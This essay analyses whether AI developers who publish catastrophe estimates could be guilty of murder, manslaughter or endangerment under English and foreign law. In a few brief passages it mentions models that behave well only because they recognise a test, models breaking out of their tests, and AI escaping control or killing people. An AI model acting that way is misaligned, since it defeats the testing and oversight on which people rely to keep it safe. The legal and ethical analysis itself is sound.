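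Duff concludes that calling an act intentional is partly a judgement about what the person must answer for. He gives the example of an examiner who fails a bad thesis, knowing that this will end the student's career. Her colleagues may agree about everything she was thinking and still disagree about whether she ruined the career intentionally, because they disagree about whether an examiner should consider the consequences for the student. If Duff is right, oblique intention depends on both a fact about the person's mind, namely what she knew, and a judgement about her responsibility. Hardly anyone would dispute that judgement when the side effect is the death of eight billion people.

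Jurors would probably hear no difference between an intended killing and an intentional one, as a lawyer might object. That would be a reason to keep the distinction out of a judge's directions, but it doesn't make the distinction false.

On Duff's account, safety research matters mainly when a person thinks deaths are probable. Duff compares a surgeon attempting a desperate operation with a terrorist who gives a warning. If the patient dies, the surgeon has not killed him intentionally, because her whole aim was to prevent his death. The terrorist aims to explode the bomb "if possible without causing death", so any deaths are a partial failure. But she will not take precautions that might stop the bomb from going off. Duff leaves open whether she kills intentionally, which he thinks depends on how serious the harm is, what sort of act caused it and whether her precautions were adequate.

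A researcher who works only on preventing AI from killing people resembles the surgeon. A chief executive who gives his safety team only the resources that will not delay the next model resembles the terrorist, although his business is lawful and the terrorist's is not. If he thought catastrophe was probable, the quality of the safety research would matter more than its existence. Extinction is the most serious harm possible, so precautions adequate for a lesser danger might not be enough.

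Duff holds that a person who thinks his action could cause harm but probably won't creates the *risk* intentionally, but is at worst reckless about the harm if it occurs. Developers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 25% are in this position.

### Bratman's three roles

The American philosopher Michael Bratman approaches intention through planning. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces his description of two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrorise the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school. He knows that the children will die and has worried about it a great deal, but has decided that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs the harm. Both are sure that they will kill the children, yet most people would say that only Terror Bomber intends to.

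Bratman explains the difference by the roles an intention plays in a person's later thinking. Andrew Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* sets out three such roles. An intention gives the person the problem of how to carry it out. It rules out conflicting plans. It also normally leads the person to try to bring about the result.

Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full. He can't also support an operation that would empty it beforehand, and if the children move to another building, he will change his target. None of this is true of Strategic Bomber. If someone evacuates the school, he will be relieved and will bomb the plant as planned.

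A developer who is certain that his system will cause human extinction, but does not want it to, is like Strategic Bomber on all three points. He spends no time working out how to make extinction more likely. If an engineer offers him a modification that would keep everyone alive and has no drawbacks, he can accept it without abandoning any plan. If people survive his first system, he won't build a second one to kill them.

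Safety research is more direct evidence here than it is for Duff. A developer who sincerely tries to keep people alive is working on the opposite problem from the one an intention to kill would give him. He could hardly hold both intentions without noticing the contradiction. But a lack of safety research would not show that he intended anyone to die, since Strategic Bomber may take no precautions either.

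The label "safety research" is, by itself, weak evidence of why a company does the work. A model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell, so a company could fund research into reliability without considering extinction. Jurors would learn more about its motives from research that had no commercial use or that drove customers away.

The two tests also suggest where to look for evidence. Duff points out that nothing in a passing thought identifies it as a decision, and that people recognise an intention from the action it belongs to. *Intention in Criminal Law* goes further, arguing that intention is not a state of mind at all, contrary to what the law assumes. Even if one doesn't accept that claim, what the developer did whenever survival and progress conflicted would be better evidence for a prosecutor than a memo stating an intention.

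### Choosing an act with its consequences

A serious objection to judging Strategic Bomber so leniently is that he knew he could not bomb the plant without killing the children. His options were to bomb the plant and kill them or not to bomb, and he chose the first.

Peet develops the objection with a nastier example. A billionaire offers Ben money to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben starts pumping, discovers that a family is inside, and carries on because he will not be paid if he stops. He does not want to kill them. Peet thinks it plausible that a person who has seriously considered a known consequence and goes ahead has decided on that consequence too, and that deciding to do something means forming an intention to do it. Together, these principles imply that Ben intended to kill the family.

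Bratman accepts something close to the first principle but rejects the second. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, defends the same combination, using the case of a father who cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview, but leaving the child at school makes him so uncomfortable that he treats it as something he predicts rather than something he is choosing. Rozeboom thinks the father has not properly made up his mind until he decides to accept leaving the child there. Even then he need not *intend* to do so, because a decision ends deliberation, whereas an intention guides what a person does next.

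A developer who says "AI will probably kill us all" as if he were forecasting the weather, and then goes back to building it, is doing what the father does. He is entitled to say that he doesn't aim at the deaths, but not to talk about his own part in them as if he were only making a prediction.

Peet proposes that intentions can involve a comparison. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he does not intend to kill them rather than let them live, because he would save them if he could keep pumping. This seems the most accurate description of a developer who is certain of doom and continues. He intends that everyone die rather than that he stop. The comparison also explains why people are torn about whether he "really" intends the deaths.

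The objection is much weaker against a developer who puts the risk at 25%. By the same reasoning, he has decided to expose everyone to a 25% risk of death rather than stop. That may be a terrible decision, but he has accepted a risk of death rather than death itself. Duff adds that someone who goes ahead when harm is only probable might have refused had it been certain, and should get the benefit of that doubt. Most developers would presumably say that they would have refused.

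### Risks and reasons

The American legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan think this attention to intention is misplaced. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), they argue that purpose, knowledge and recklessness are versions of a single fault, which is showing too little concern for other people by taking risks without good enough reason. On their view, how culpable someone is depends only on what risks he believed he was taking and why he took them.

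On this view, a person who knows that his act will kill is taking a risk of nearly 100%, which differs from smaller risks only in degree. Someone who aims to kill is usually more culpable because wanting a person dead is such a bad reason for acting, and it remains a bad reason even when the chance of success is tiny.

A 25% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to two billion expected deaths. English law puts someone who knowingly kills one person in a worse category than someone who takes that risk, but Alexander and Ferzan would require a far better reason for taking the risk than for the killing. They would also see little difference between a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 94% and one who puts it at 99%, although the Woollin direction might make only the second a murderer.

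This is an attractive account of blame, but it would be harder for a jury to use, because jurors would have to decide how much the benefits of AI were worth before they could decide how culpable the developer was. It also doesn't show that aiming at a result and foreseeing it are the same. Terror Bomber will follow the children to another building and Strategic Bomber won't, so the distinction helps predict what they will do next, whatever its moral weight.

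### People who want AI to replace humanity

The developers discussed so far regard extinction as a disaster, but some people in and around the field have said they would welcome, or at least accept, a future in which AI replaces humanity.

Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for, but not fear, "the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". Max Tegmark recalls in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, told Musk at a party that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. That is another guest's memory of a conversation, so it is weaker evidence than Sutton's own talk. Guillaume Verdon, who later founded an AI chip company, co-wrote a statement of "effective accelerationism" in 2022 under a pseudonym. It says the movement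 has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

Someone who built an AI system in order to kill everyone would not need to think it would probably work to have a direct intention to kill, just as the man throwing a brick at the bicycle does not need to expect a hit. A developer who hoped to exterminate humanity and gave himself a 1% chance of success would have that intention, even if all his colleagues thought catastrophe was more likely than he did.

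None of the three statements expresses that hope. People could have fewer children, live out their lives and leave the world to machines without anyone being killed. Someone who works towards that future intends humanity to end without intending any person to die. Murder requires an intention to kill or seriously injure a living person, so this aim does not meet the requirement.

It would be different if he thought that AI could take over only by killing people and set out to make it do so, because the deaths would then be his means. A person who wants AI to be in charge and expects it to kill anyone who resists falls between these two cases. By the test of failure he doesn't intend those deaths, since he would be just as pleased if no one resisted. A court would therefore have to apply the Woollin direction and ask whether he thought the deaths were virtually certain.

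But some results are so closely bound together that nobody can aim at one and merely foresee the other. Duff discusses a man who wants to try out his new guillotine and says that he intends to cut off someone's head but not to kill him. Similarly, if by "replacement" a person means that no humans should be left by next year, he can't aim at it without aiming at their deaths.

Welcoming a result is also different from acting for it, as with the lecturer and the failing grade. A researcher may enjoy the mathematics, need the salary and be glad that machines will succeed humans. He intends that succession only if it is part of why he does the work. Duff suggests asking whether he would still do the work if he thought succession impossible, and whether he would change jobs if he saw a much better way to bring it about. The answers may not settle what he intends, because a person may have two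 reasons, each sufficient by itself, and intend both results.

Whether someone can intend a result also depends on how much control they have over it. Duff argues that a poor darts player cannot intend to hit the triple twenty and can only throw at the top of the board and hope. A junior engineer who would like AI to replace humanity is in much the same position, since the result depends on thousands of other people. A chief executive who can order the final training run and remove its safeguards is more like a skilled player.

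A developer's safety research would be ambiguous evidence of what he was aiming at. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity might still care a great deal about giving it good values, so that it would be a worthy successor. Jurors would need to know whether the developer was also trying to keep people alive.

The table shows how the definitions treat five people who build AI. The third row assumes that the deaths really were virtually certain.

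| What the person wants and expects | Sidgwick | Duff's test of failure | Bratman's roles | English law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreads catastrophe, puts it at 25% | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended |
| Dreads catastrophe, puts it at 60% | Intended | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended |
| Does not care, puts it at 99.9% | Intended | Not intended, but brought about intentionally | Not intended | Jury may find intention |
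| Wants a peaceful succession, puts mass killing at 5% | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended |
| Wants AI to kill everyone, puts it at 5% | Intended | Intended | Intended | Directly intended |

### How people judge in experiments

Jurors probably don't know Duff's or Bratman's accounts of intention. Psychologists and philosophers have tested how laypeople use words such as "intentionally", beginning with Knobe's (2003) experiment in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*.

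Knobe approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each one of two short stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits. In one story the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted effect. Knobe reports that 82% of those who read the first story said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. A second pair of stories produced similar results. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a replication project, repeated the chairman experiment with nearly 8,000 people and again found a very large difference.

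Duff had described the same asymmetry thirteen years earlier. He imagined an employer who opens a factory in a poor area because labour is cheap there, knowing that this will help the unemployed. Duff thought the employer does not help them intentionally, although he would be answerable for a harmful side effect he foresaw just as clearly. One would expect Knobe's result if ordinary people use "intentionally" as Duff says they do, partly to assign blame.

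This result counts against developers less than it first seems to, even though extinction is a worse side effect than pollution. The vice-president tells the chairman that the programme *will* harm the environment, whereas developers say that catastrophe *may* happen. The chairman also says that he doesn't care. The wording of the question matters too. Peet notes that in similar cases most people who say that an agent brought about a side effect *intentionally* will not say that he *intended* it. English jurors have to decide whether the defendant intended the result, so the 82% figure probably overstates how many would decide against the chairman.

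A developer's regret may help him more than it should. In *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, Strohmaier and Kneer ran five experiments, with 1,446 participants in total, about a company director who causes a harmful side effect. Both lawyers and lay people judged that morally bad directors acted more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than good ones. Participants also thought failure had been more likely when the director was bad. A developer who seems conscientious might therefore persuade jurors that he foresaw less than he did. If he warned of extinction while becoming a billionaire, jurors might instead conclude that he foresaw more than he did.

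Legal training does not seem to remove these effects. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects* (2017), gave a story of the same type to 32 professional judges in France. The judges were more likely to call a side effect intentional when it was worse, although the severity of a result has no bearing on whether someone intended it. On that pattern, people would be most likely to call a side effect intentional when it was a global catastrophe. But the sample was small, and Strohmaier and Kneer found only limited and inconsistent effects of severity in a much larger one. The evidence that severity increases *blame* is stronger. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments in which people blamed and punished identical reckless acts more harshly when the harm was severe.

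In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) asked members of the public to judge people who caused harm in various states of mind, using the categories of the American Model Penal Code. According to Vanderbilt University (2011), no one had tested the code so rigorously in the fifty years since it appeared. Participants could usually recognise purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but they could not reliably tell knowing conduct from reckless conduct. That finding is the closest to the developers' case, and the distinction is roughly the boundary between oblique intention and recklessness in England. The researchers' suggested reforms include better jury instructions and abandoning the distinction, perhaps only for homicide (ABA Journal, *Jurors Confuse Knowing and Reckless Conduct, Study Finds*).

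English jurors have an easier task in one respect, because the direction has them apply a single threshold rather than sort people into four categories. A developer's published percentage would also help, because "practically certain" and "aware of a substantial risk" are easy to confuse, while 99% and 25% are harder to mix up.

Knowing and suspecting may be different states of mind even though jurors have difficulty telling them apart. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020) describes an experiment in which volunteers decided, while their brains were scanned, whether to carry a suitcase that might contain contraband. The researchers varied the probability that it did, so that volunteers sometimes knew what they were carrying and sometimes knew only that there was a risk. A computer program could use the scans to distinguish the two states, although the order in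 which volunteers received the information also mattered. This supports the view that the two states are different. But no scan of that kind could settle whether knowing is a form of *intending*, and the volunteers were judging a fact about a suitcase, not the future effects of a new technology.

Jurors at a real trial would also know that the disaster had happened. Learning of a harmful outcome tends to make people think it was more likely beforehand, so jurors might doubt that a developer saw only a 10% risk. His best evidence might be the same public estimate that made him sound alarming, because he gave it before the disaster.

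## What the law calls it when the test is not met

A developer who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% has a good answer to a murder charge, because he did not think the deaths were virtually certain. But in saying so he admits he knew of the risk, and a person who knowingly takes an unreasonable risk is reckless. If his system killed people, he could be guilty of manslaughter.

### Awareness of a risk

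The House of Lords settled the current definition of recklessness in R v G in 2003. Two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop in Newport Pagnell, thrown them under a plastic wheelie bin and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out on the concrete. It spread to the shop and caused about £1 million of damage. Under a 1981 decision, a person could be reckless without thinking about the risk if it would have been obvious to a reasonable adult. The jury therefore convicted the boys of arson.

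The House of Lords quashed the convictions and abandoned the older rule. Lord Bingham thought it neither moral nor just to convict someone, least of all a child, because of what another person would have foreseen. The defendant must now have been aware of the risk himself. A developer who has published an estimate of the chance of extinction can't claim, as the boys did, to have been unaware of the risk.

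The definition sets no minimum probability. A man who fires a gun at a friend for fun, knowing that there is one live round among a hundred blanks, meets it because he is aware of a 1% risk and has no good reason to take it. For a developer, the relevant figure is again the risk from his own system, which may be well below his overall p(doom). This helps him less here than under the Woollin direction, because a developer who thinks his own system has a 4% chance of killing everyone is plainly aware of a risk.

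Jurors decide for themselves whether the risk was unreasonable in the circumstances the defendant knew about. A developer can rely on what he knew about his rivals, his test results or the likely medical benefits, but not on his own opinion that a 10% chance of killing everyone was acceptable.

### Manslaughter without an intention to kill

Many manslaughter convictions rest on a separate crime, such as a punch that makes someone fall and hit his head. Training or releasing a model is not usually a crime, so a prosecutor would normally have to allege reckless or gross negligence manslaughter instead.

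According to the Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025), a person commits reckless manslaughter by killing with foresight of a risk of death or serious injury. Prosecutors rarely charge it because another kind of manslaughter usually fits. The academic Findlay Stark has argued that reckless manslaughter doesn't exist as a separate offence. In one case, a driver named Lidar drove off while a man was hanging half inside his car. The man fell under a wheel and died, and the Court of Appeal upheld Lidar's conviction for reckless manslaughter.

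Gross negligence manslaughter does not require the defendant to have noticed the danger. In the leading case, an anaesthetist named Adomako did not notice for several minutes that his patient's breathing tube had come loose. The prosecution must prove that the defendant breached a duty of care to the victim, that there was a serious and obvious risk of death, and that the conduct was bad enough for the jury to call it criminal.

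This offence could cover an optimistic developer who never thought his system dangerous, but it would be difficult to prove that the risk was obvious. In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist who had failed to examine the backs of a boy's eyes properly and so missed the condition that later killed him. The court held that jurors must consider what would have been obvious to someone with the knowledge she had at the time, not what she would have learned from a proper examination. A developer who skipped his safety tests could likewise argue that the risk was not obvious from what he knew. He could also point to the many experts who think catastrophe unlikely.

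A developer who has warned of extinction for years fits recklessness better than gross negligence. The Law Commission describes gross negligence as "culpable inadvertence", whereas a reckless killer was "actively aware" of the danger and went ahead anyway.

Manslaughter can still bring a life sentence because it covers killings that range from a moment's terrible carelessness at work to conduct almost as bad as murder. The judge therefore chooses between life and a fixed number of years. Sentencing guidelines for gross negligence manslaughter run from one year to eighteen, or higher in exceptional cases, and judges usually reserve life sentences for very grave crimes by people who remain dangerous. Someone who knowingly risked everyone's life and killed thousands would be an obvious candidate for a life sentence.

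### Whether the risk can be reasonable

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues against developers by analogy. A passenger is in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

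Häggström thinks the leaders of AI companies have an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk they are taking, it falls on eight billion people rather than four, and unlike the driver, they have not asked the people they are endangering. Häggström accepts that a powerful new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks the possible harm is many orders of magnitude greater.

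Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He hesitates to treat that figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. A developer who puts the risk at 10%, or 800 million expected deaths, can't rely on this concern, because 10% is not a tiny probability.

In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a member of the public should not normally face more than a one in 10,000 chance of death a year from an activity that serves the wider interest of society. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade averages at least 1% a year, a hundred times that limit. The limit is guidance for industries such as nuclear power and does not define recklessness, but a prosecutor would show it to a jury.

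The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wants AI development to continue, proposed that each person choose a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept from it. Häggström reports that Aaronson set his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't justify a risk five or ten times as large.

Häggström doubts that present tests can reassure anyone, which is a problem for any developer who says he will test each model and release it only if the results are reassuring. Testers can't cover every situation a model will meet, a capable model may behave well only because it recognises the test, and testers have to use the model before they know whether it is safe. These are good reasons to distrust a clean result, but a bad result would still be useful. Jurors would probably think better of a developer who ran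 imperfect tests and acted on them than of one who ran none.

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project faced a smaller version of the problem when they considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead, although three of them still called further work "highly desirable" in a report dated 1946. The case gives some support for taking a remote risk in wartime, but not for taking one that the person responsible puts at 10%.

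Häggström wants developers to prove that the risk is small before they release a model. In a criminal court, the prosecution would have to make jurors sure that taking the risk was unreasonable. If jurors thought a developer's reasons might have been good enough, they would have to acquit him.

### The value of the benefits

The obvious defence is that AI could also save many lives. About 60 million people die each year, and Amodei and Hassabis hope that AI will cure most diseases. The table shows how many deaths AI would have to prevent, if all went well, to balance the expected deaths from a catastrophe.

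| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Deaths AI must prevent if it goes well | Equivalent in years of worldwide deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 81 million | 1.3 |
| 10% | 800 million | 889 million | 15 |
| 25% | 2 billion | 2.7 billion | 44 |

A developer who expected AI to end disease and ageing could therefore think even a 25% risk worth taking. But the table compares building AI now with never building it, and he could also build it later. At most about 60 million people would die because of a year's delay. Each percentage point of risk means 80 million expected deaths, so waiting a year would save lives on average if it lowered the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

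Suppose one developer puts the risk at 25% and thinks that ten more years of alignment research would reduce it to 10%. Waiting would avoid 1.2 billion expected deaths and allow at most 600 million others, so he should wait. Another puts the risk at 10% and thinks ten years would reduce it only to 8%. Waiting would avoid only 160 million expected deaths, so he should go ahead if AI would prevent every other death. If it would prevent only a quarter of them, the two choices are about equal.

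The disagreement is therefore partly about how much safer AI would become if everyone took longer to build it. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests that more time could help a great deal. The disagreement is also about whose lives count. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 million billion people could yet live on Earth. If their lives count, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any plausible delay. Häggström prefers to leave them out of the argument because he considers the danger to people now alive reason enough. Homicide law leaves them out as well, since it protects only living people.

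Counting lives may not be the right way to decide, either. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 25% chance of killing the patient if the patient agrees, but may not perform it on an unwilling stranger just because the average result would be good. Most people have never agreed to the risk from AI, and many are young and healthy and would lose more from a catastrophe than they could soon gain from a cure.

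But nobody could build a power station or an airport if every person affected had a veto. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which well-informed voters treat AI risk as a central issue. Developers could answer that governments have heard their warnings and let them continue. That would carry some weight with a jury, but a government can leave something legal without approving it, and no British government has told voters that it accepts a 10% chance of their deaths.

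### Building in order to lower the risk

A developer has a stronger defence if he believes his work makes catastrophe less likely. The developer in the earlier example thinks the overall risk is 25% with his company in the race and 35% without it. His own system has a 4% chance of killing everyone, but he believes taking part reduces the expected number of deaths by 800 million. It is hard to call his decision unreasonable given those beliefs.

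A developer who thinks all the companies are equally dangerous has no such defence, because he doesn't believe his company makes anyone safer. The decision looks much worse for a developer who thinks his company is making the others rush and adding ten percentage points to the risk. All three would report a p(doom) of 25%, so readers can't tell from the published figure alone who is reckless.

The defence depends on what the developer knows about his rivals. Under R v G, jurors consider the circumstances "known to him", and nobody can strictly know that a rival would have built a more dangerous system. A court might accept an honest belief instead, but jurors could still reject his decision to act on it. They might ask whether he could have lowered the risk without building anything, perhaps by working for a government or an independent safety group.

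The strength of this defence varies with the job. An alignment researcher who barely speeds up a company but might make its systems safer has a good case even at a high p(doom). A chief executive has a weaker case, since investors and competitors react to what he does. Unless he could show that he was reducing the danger, a jury would probably find a risk of 10% to 25% unreasonable, because a developer who waited could still get most of the benefits.

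### The proposals of June 2026

The Law Commission has proposed ending the doubt about whether reckless manslaughter exists. A defendant would be guilty if he caused a death, was aware of a risk that his conduct would cause death or serious injury, and took that risk unreasonably in the circumstances "as they knew or believed them to be". A developer who was honestly mistaken about how close a dangerous rival was to finishing could rely on the words "or believed".

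Under the Law Commission's proposals, reckless manslaughter would be in the lowest of three tiers of homicide, with gross negligence manslaughter and manslaughter by an unlawful and dangerous act, below first-degree and second-degree murder. The Commission places reckless killers at the "top end" of manslaughter, and the maximum sentence would still be life. The second tier would also include a new verdict of "murder with a partial defence", for people who meant to kill but had, for example, a mental condition that reduced their responsibility.

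In 2006 the Law Commission wanted to treat some reckless killers as murderers. According to its call for evidence, second-degree murder would have included killing by someone who intended to cause a "fear or risk of injury" and was aware of a serious risk of death. A risk was serious if it was "more than insignificant or remote".

That plan could have covered a developer with a p(doom) of 10%. He is certain that he is creating a risk, though not that anyone will die. Under the same report's definition of oblique intention, jurors might therefore have found that he intended the *risk*, and convicted him of second-degree murder if people died. The government never adopted the plan, explaining that "the time is not right" for such a large reform (quoted in Summers, 2026, *Reform of the law of homicide*).

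The Law Commission's 2026 proposals appear to leave the law on oblique intention unchanged. None of the questions in its summary of the 2026 paper is about the meaning of intention. In 2025 the Commission had asked whether Parliament should define the fault elements of homicide. It reported a suggestion by the law professor Victor Tadros that Parliament define intention narrowly and then list any other states of mind that should be enough for murder. Under that approach, a developer who was certain of catastrophe could be convicted of murder without a finding that he intended the deaths.

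The new tiers would still affect how courts used the Woollin direction. Suppose a developer is virtually certain that his system will seriously injure people but thinks it will probably not kill anyone. If someone dies, he can be guilty of murder under current law, which carries a mandatory life sentence. Under the proposals, the offence would be second-degree murder, and the judge could pass a shorter sentence. A developer who was certain of extinction would face a charge of first-degree murder, because he would have foreseen deaths.

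The Law Commission still has to consult on defences and sentencing before its final report in 2028. The government would then have to accept the recommendations, and Parliament would have to legislate. A court would normally apply the present law to a developer who trained a model before any new law took effect.

### The same state of mind in other countries

In August 1983 staff at a motel near Uluru, in central Australia, threw a truck driver named Douglas Crabbe out of the bar. He came back and drove his truck through the wall, killing five people. In his case, the High Court of Australia held in 1985 that a person who kills someone is guilty of murder if he knew that death or really serious harm was probable, but that knowing it was possible is not enough.

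A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% would therefore be in far more danger of a murder conviction in Australia than in England. Even 25% might be enough, because High Court judges said in a Tasmanian case the following year that "likely" could mean a real and not remote chance, whether above or below 50%. The law varies between states, and New South Wales requires foresight of probable death. The judges in Crabbe also said that a surgeon who competently performs a dangerous but necessary operation is not a murderer, so a developer could still argue that his work was justified.

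The American Model Penal Code's "practically certain" test gives much the same results for murder as the English one. But the Code also treats a reckless killing as murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". A Pennsylvania case from before the Code illustrates this kind of killing. During a game, a 17-year-old named Malone held a revolver with one bullet in its five chambers against his friend's side and pulled the trigger three times. The friend died, and in 1946 the state's highest court upheld Malone's conviction for second-degree murder. The court put the chance of a shot at about 60%.

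A single pull of Malone's trigger would have carried a 20% risk, which is within the range AI developers have given for catastrophe. But the Code's test also depends on the defendant's attitude and reasons. Malone was playing a game, while a developer who spent heavily on safety could say that he was not indifferent. If jurors believed him but still thought the risk unjustifiable, he would be guilty of manslaughter.

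German and South African courts use a concept called *dolus eventualis*, under which a person can intend a result that he foresees as possible and accepts. In a German case decided in 1955, two robbers first tried to stun their victim with a sandbag because they were afraid that strangling him with a leather belt might kill him. The sandbag burst, so they used the belt, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice held that they had intended his death, although they had not wanted it, because they had accepted that he might die and went ahead in order to rob him.

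In German law, someone who seriously trusts that the harm will not happen is only negligent, but a vague hope is not enough. The maximum sentence for negligent killing is five years, so a developer could face a short sentence or a very long one, depending on whether the court judged his optimism to be serious trust or vague hope.

South African judges made this distinction in a case much like Häggström's taxi ride. In 2010 Jacob Humphreys was driving fourteen children to school in a minibus when he overtook a queue of cars at a level crossing and went around the lowered barrier. A train hit the minibus and killed ten of the children. The trial court convicted him of murder, but the Supreme Court of Appeal reduced this to culpable homicide, the South African equivalent of manslaughter. It accepted that he had foreseen a fatal crash but not that he had reconciled himself to one. He had made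 the same crossing safely before, and he was risking his own life as well.

An AI developer could make both of Humphreys's arguments. His company has released many models without causing a catastrophe, and he and his family would die in an extinction too. But a developer who has publicly put the chance of disaster at 25% has thought about the risk far longer than Humphreys did. Prosecutors might also quote Anthropic's description of its strategy as a "calculated bet". The same South African court convicted the athlete Oscar Pistorius of murder in 2015 for firing four shots through a toilet door, reasoning that he had gambled with the life of whoever was behind it.

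The International Criminal Court uses a stricter test. Under Article 30 of its statute, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Some of the court's judges suggested in 2007 that this included *dolus eventualis*, but its appeal judges required virtual certainty in 2014. The court tries only crimes such as genocide and crimes against humanity, so it probably could not try a reckless AI release.

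The table applies these rules to a developer who dreads catastrophe, on the assumption that his system killed people, his estimate was about that system, the prosecution has proved causation, and the risk was unreasonable.

| Law | 10% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Manslaughter | Manslaughter | Borderline murder |
| Australia, under Crabbe | Probably manslaughter | Probably murder | Murder |
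| Model Penal Code | Probably manslaughter | Probably murder | Murder |
| Germany | Probably negligent killing | Arguably intentional killing | Intentional killing |
| South Africa | Probably culpable homicide | Arguably murder | Murder |
| International Criminal Court, Article 30 | No intent | No intent | Borderline |

A developer who thought catastrophe 50% likely and would be guilty of manslaughter in London could well be guilty of murder in Melbourne. Australian and American rules treat some unintended killings as murder, so courts there would not have to find that he intended the deaths. German and South African judges would have to find that he intended them, but in a sense broad enough to include someone who hopes they won't happen.

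### Prosecuting the danger itself

All these offences require a death, so they are of little use in preventing extinction. Some opponents of AI development have therefore suggested prosecuting developers for reckless endangerment. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits this offence by recklessly doing something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. Supporters of the idea compare AI companies with a firm that builds a bridge from poor materials.

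English law has no general offence of this kind. The nearest equivalent is the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect the public from risks created by their work as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London for exposing people outside to the risk of legionnaires' disease from its cooling system, although the prosecution had not proved that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. Managers can be personally guilty if the employer's offence resulted from their consent, connivance or neglect.

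The usual objection to prosecuting AI developers for endangerment is that courts want a record of similar harm. Nobody needs an expert to explain why firing a gun into a crowd is dangerous, and legionnaires' disease had killed people before the museum's case. No AI system has tried to exterminate humanity, so prosecutors would have to prove the danger from theory, laboratory experiments and much smaller incidents.

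The objection is about evidence, not the definition of the offence. Someone who builds a new kind of bomb in a block of flats endangers his neighbours, even if no bomb of that design has gone off before. People understand explosions well enough to predict what it would do, but experts don't understand superintelligence that well, and they disagree about whether present methods would make it dangerous.

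The developers' own estimates fill only part of this gap. They are strong evidence that the developers were aware of a risk and, because developers are experts, some evidence that the risk exists. But a court might hesitate to treat an informal percentage as proof of a danger that other experts deny. Relying on these estimates would also make the people who had warned the public most frankly the easiest to convict, which would give others a reason to keep quiet.

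Deaths linked to chatbots would support only a narrower charge. They might help show that a company knew its product could encourage a suicidal or violent user, but they are weak evidence that a future system will escape human control. A prosecutor would have a better case with evidence that a particular model had repeatedly broken out of its tests and that the developer released it anyway. The jury could then judge the danger from that model's observed behaviour, without having to settle the whole argument about superintelligence.

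Reckless endangerment is also only a minor crime under the Model Penal Code, with a maximum sentence of one year. That penalty might deter an engineer more than a billionaire, and the dangerous system could already be in use by the time of a trial.

The Code makes one kind of danger easier to prove. It presumes that anyone who knowingly points a gun at another person is reckless and has created a danger, whether or not he believed the gun was loaded. Legislators could do something similar for AI by naming the dangerous conduct in advance, such as training a system above a certain capability without an approved safety plan. Prosecutors would then have to prove that a developer did this, rather than persuade jurors to agree on the probability of human extinction.
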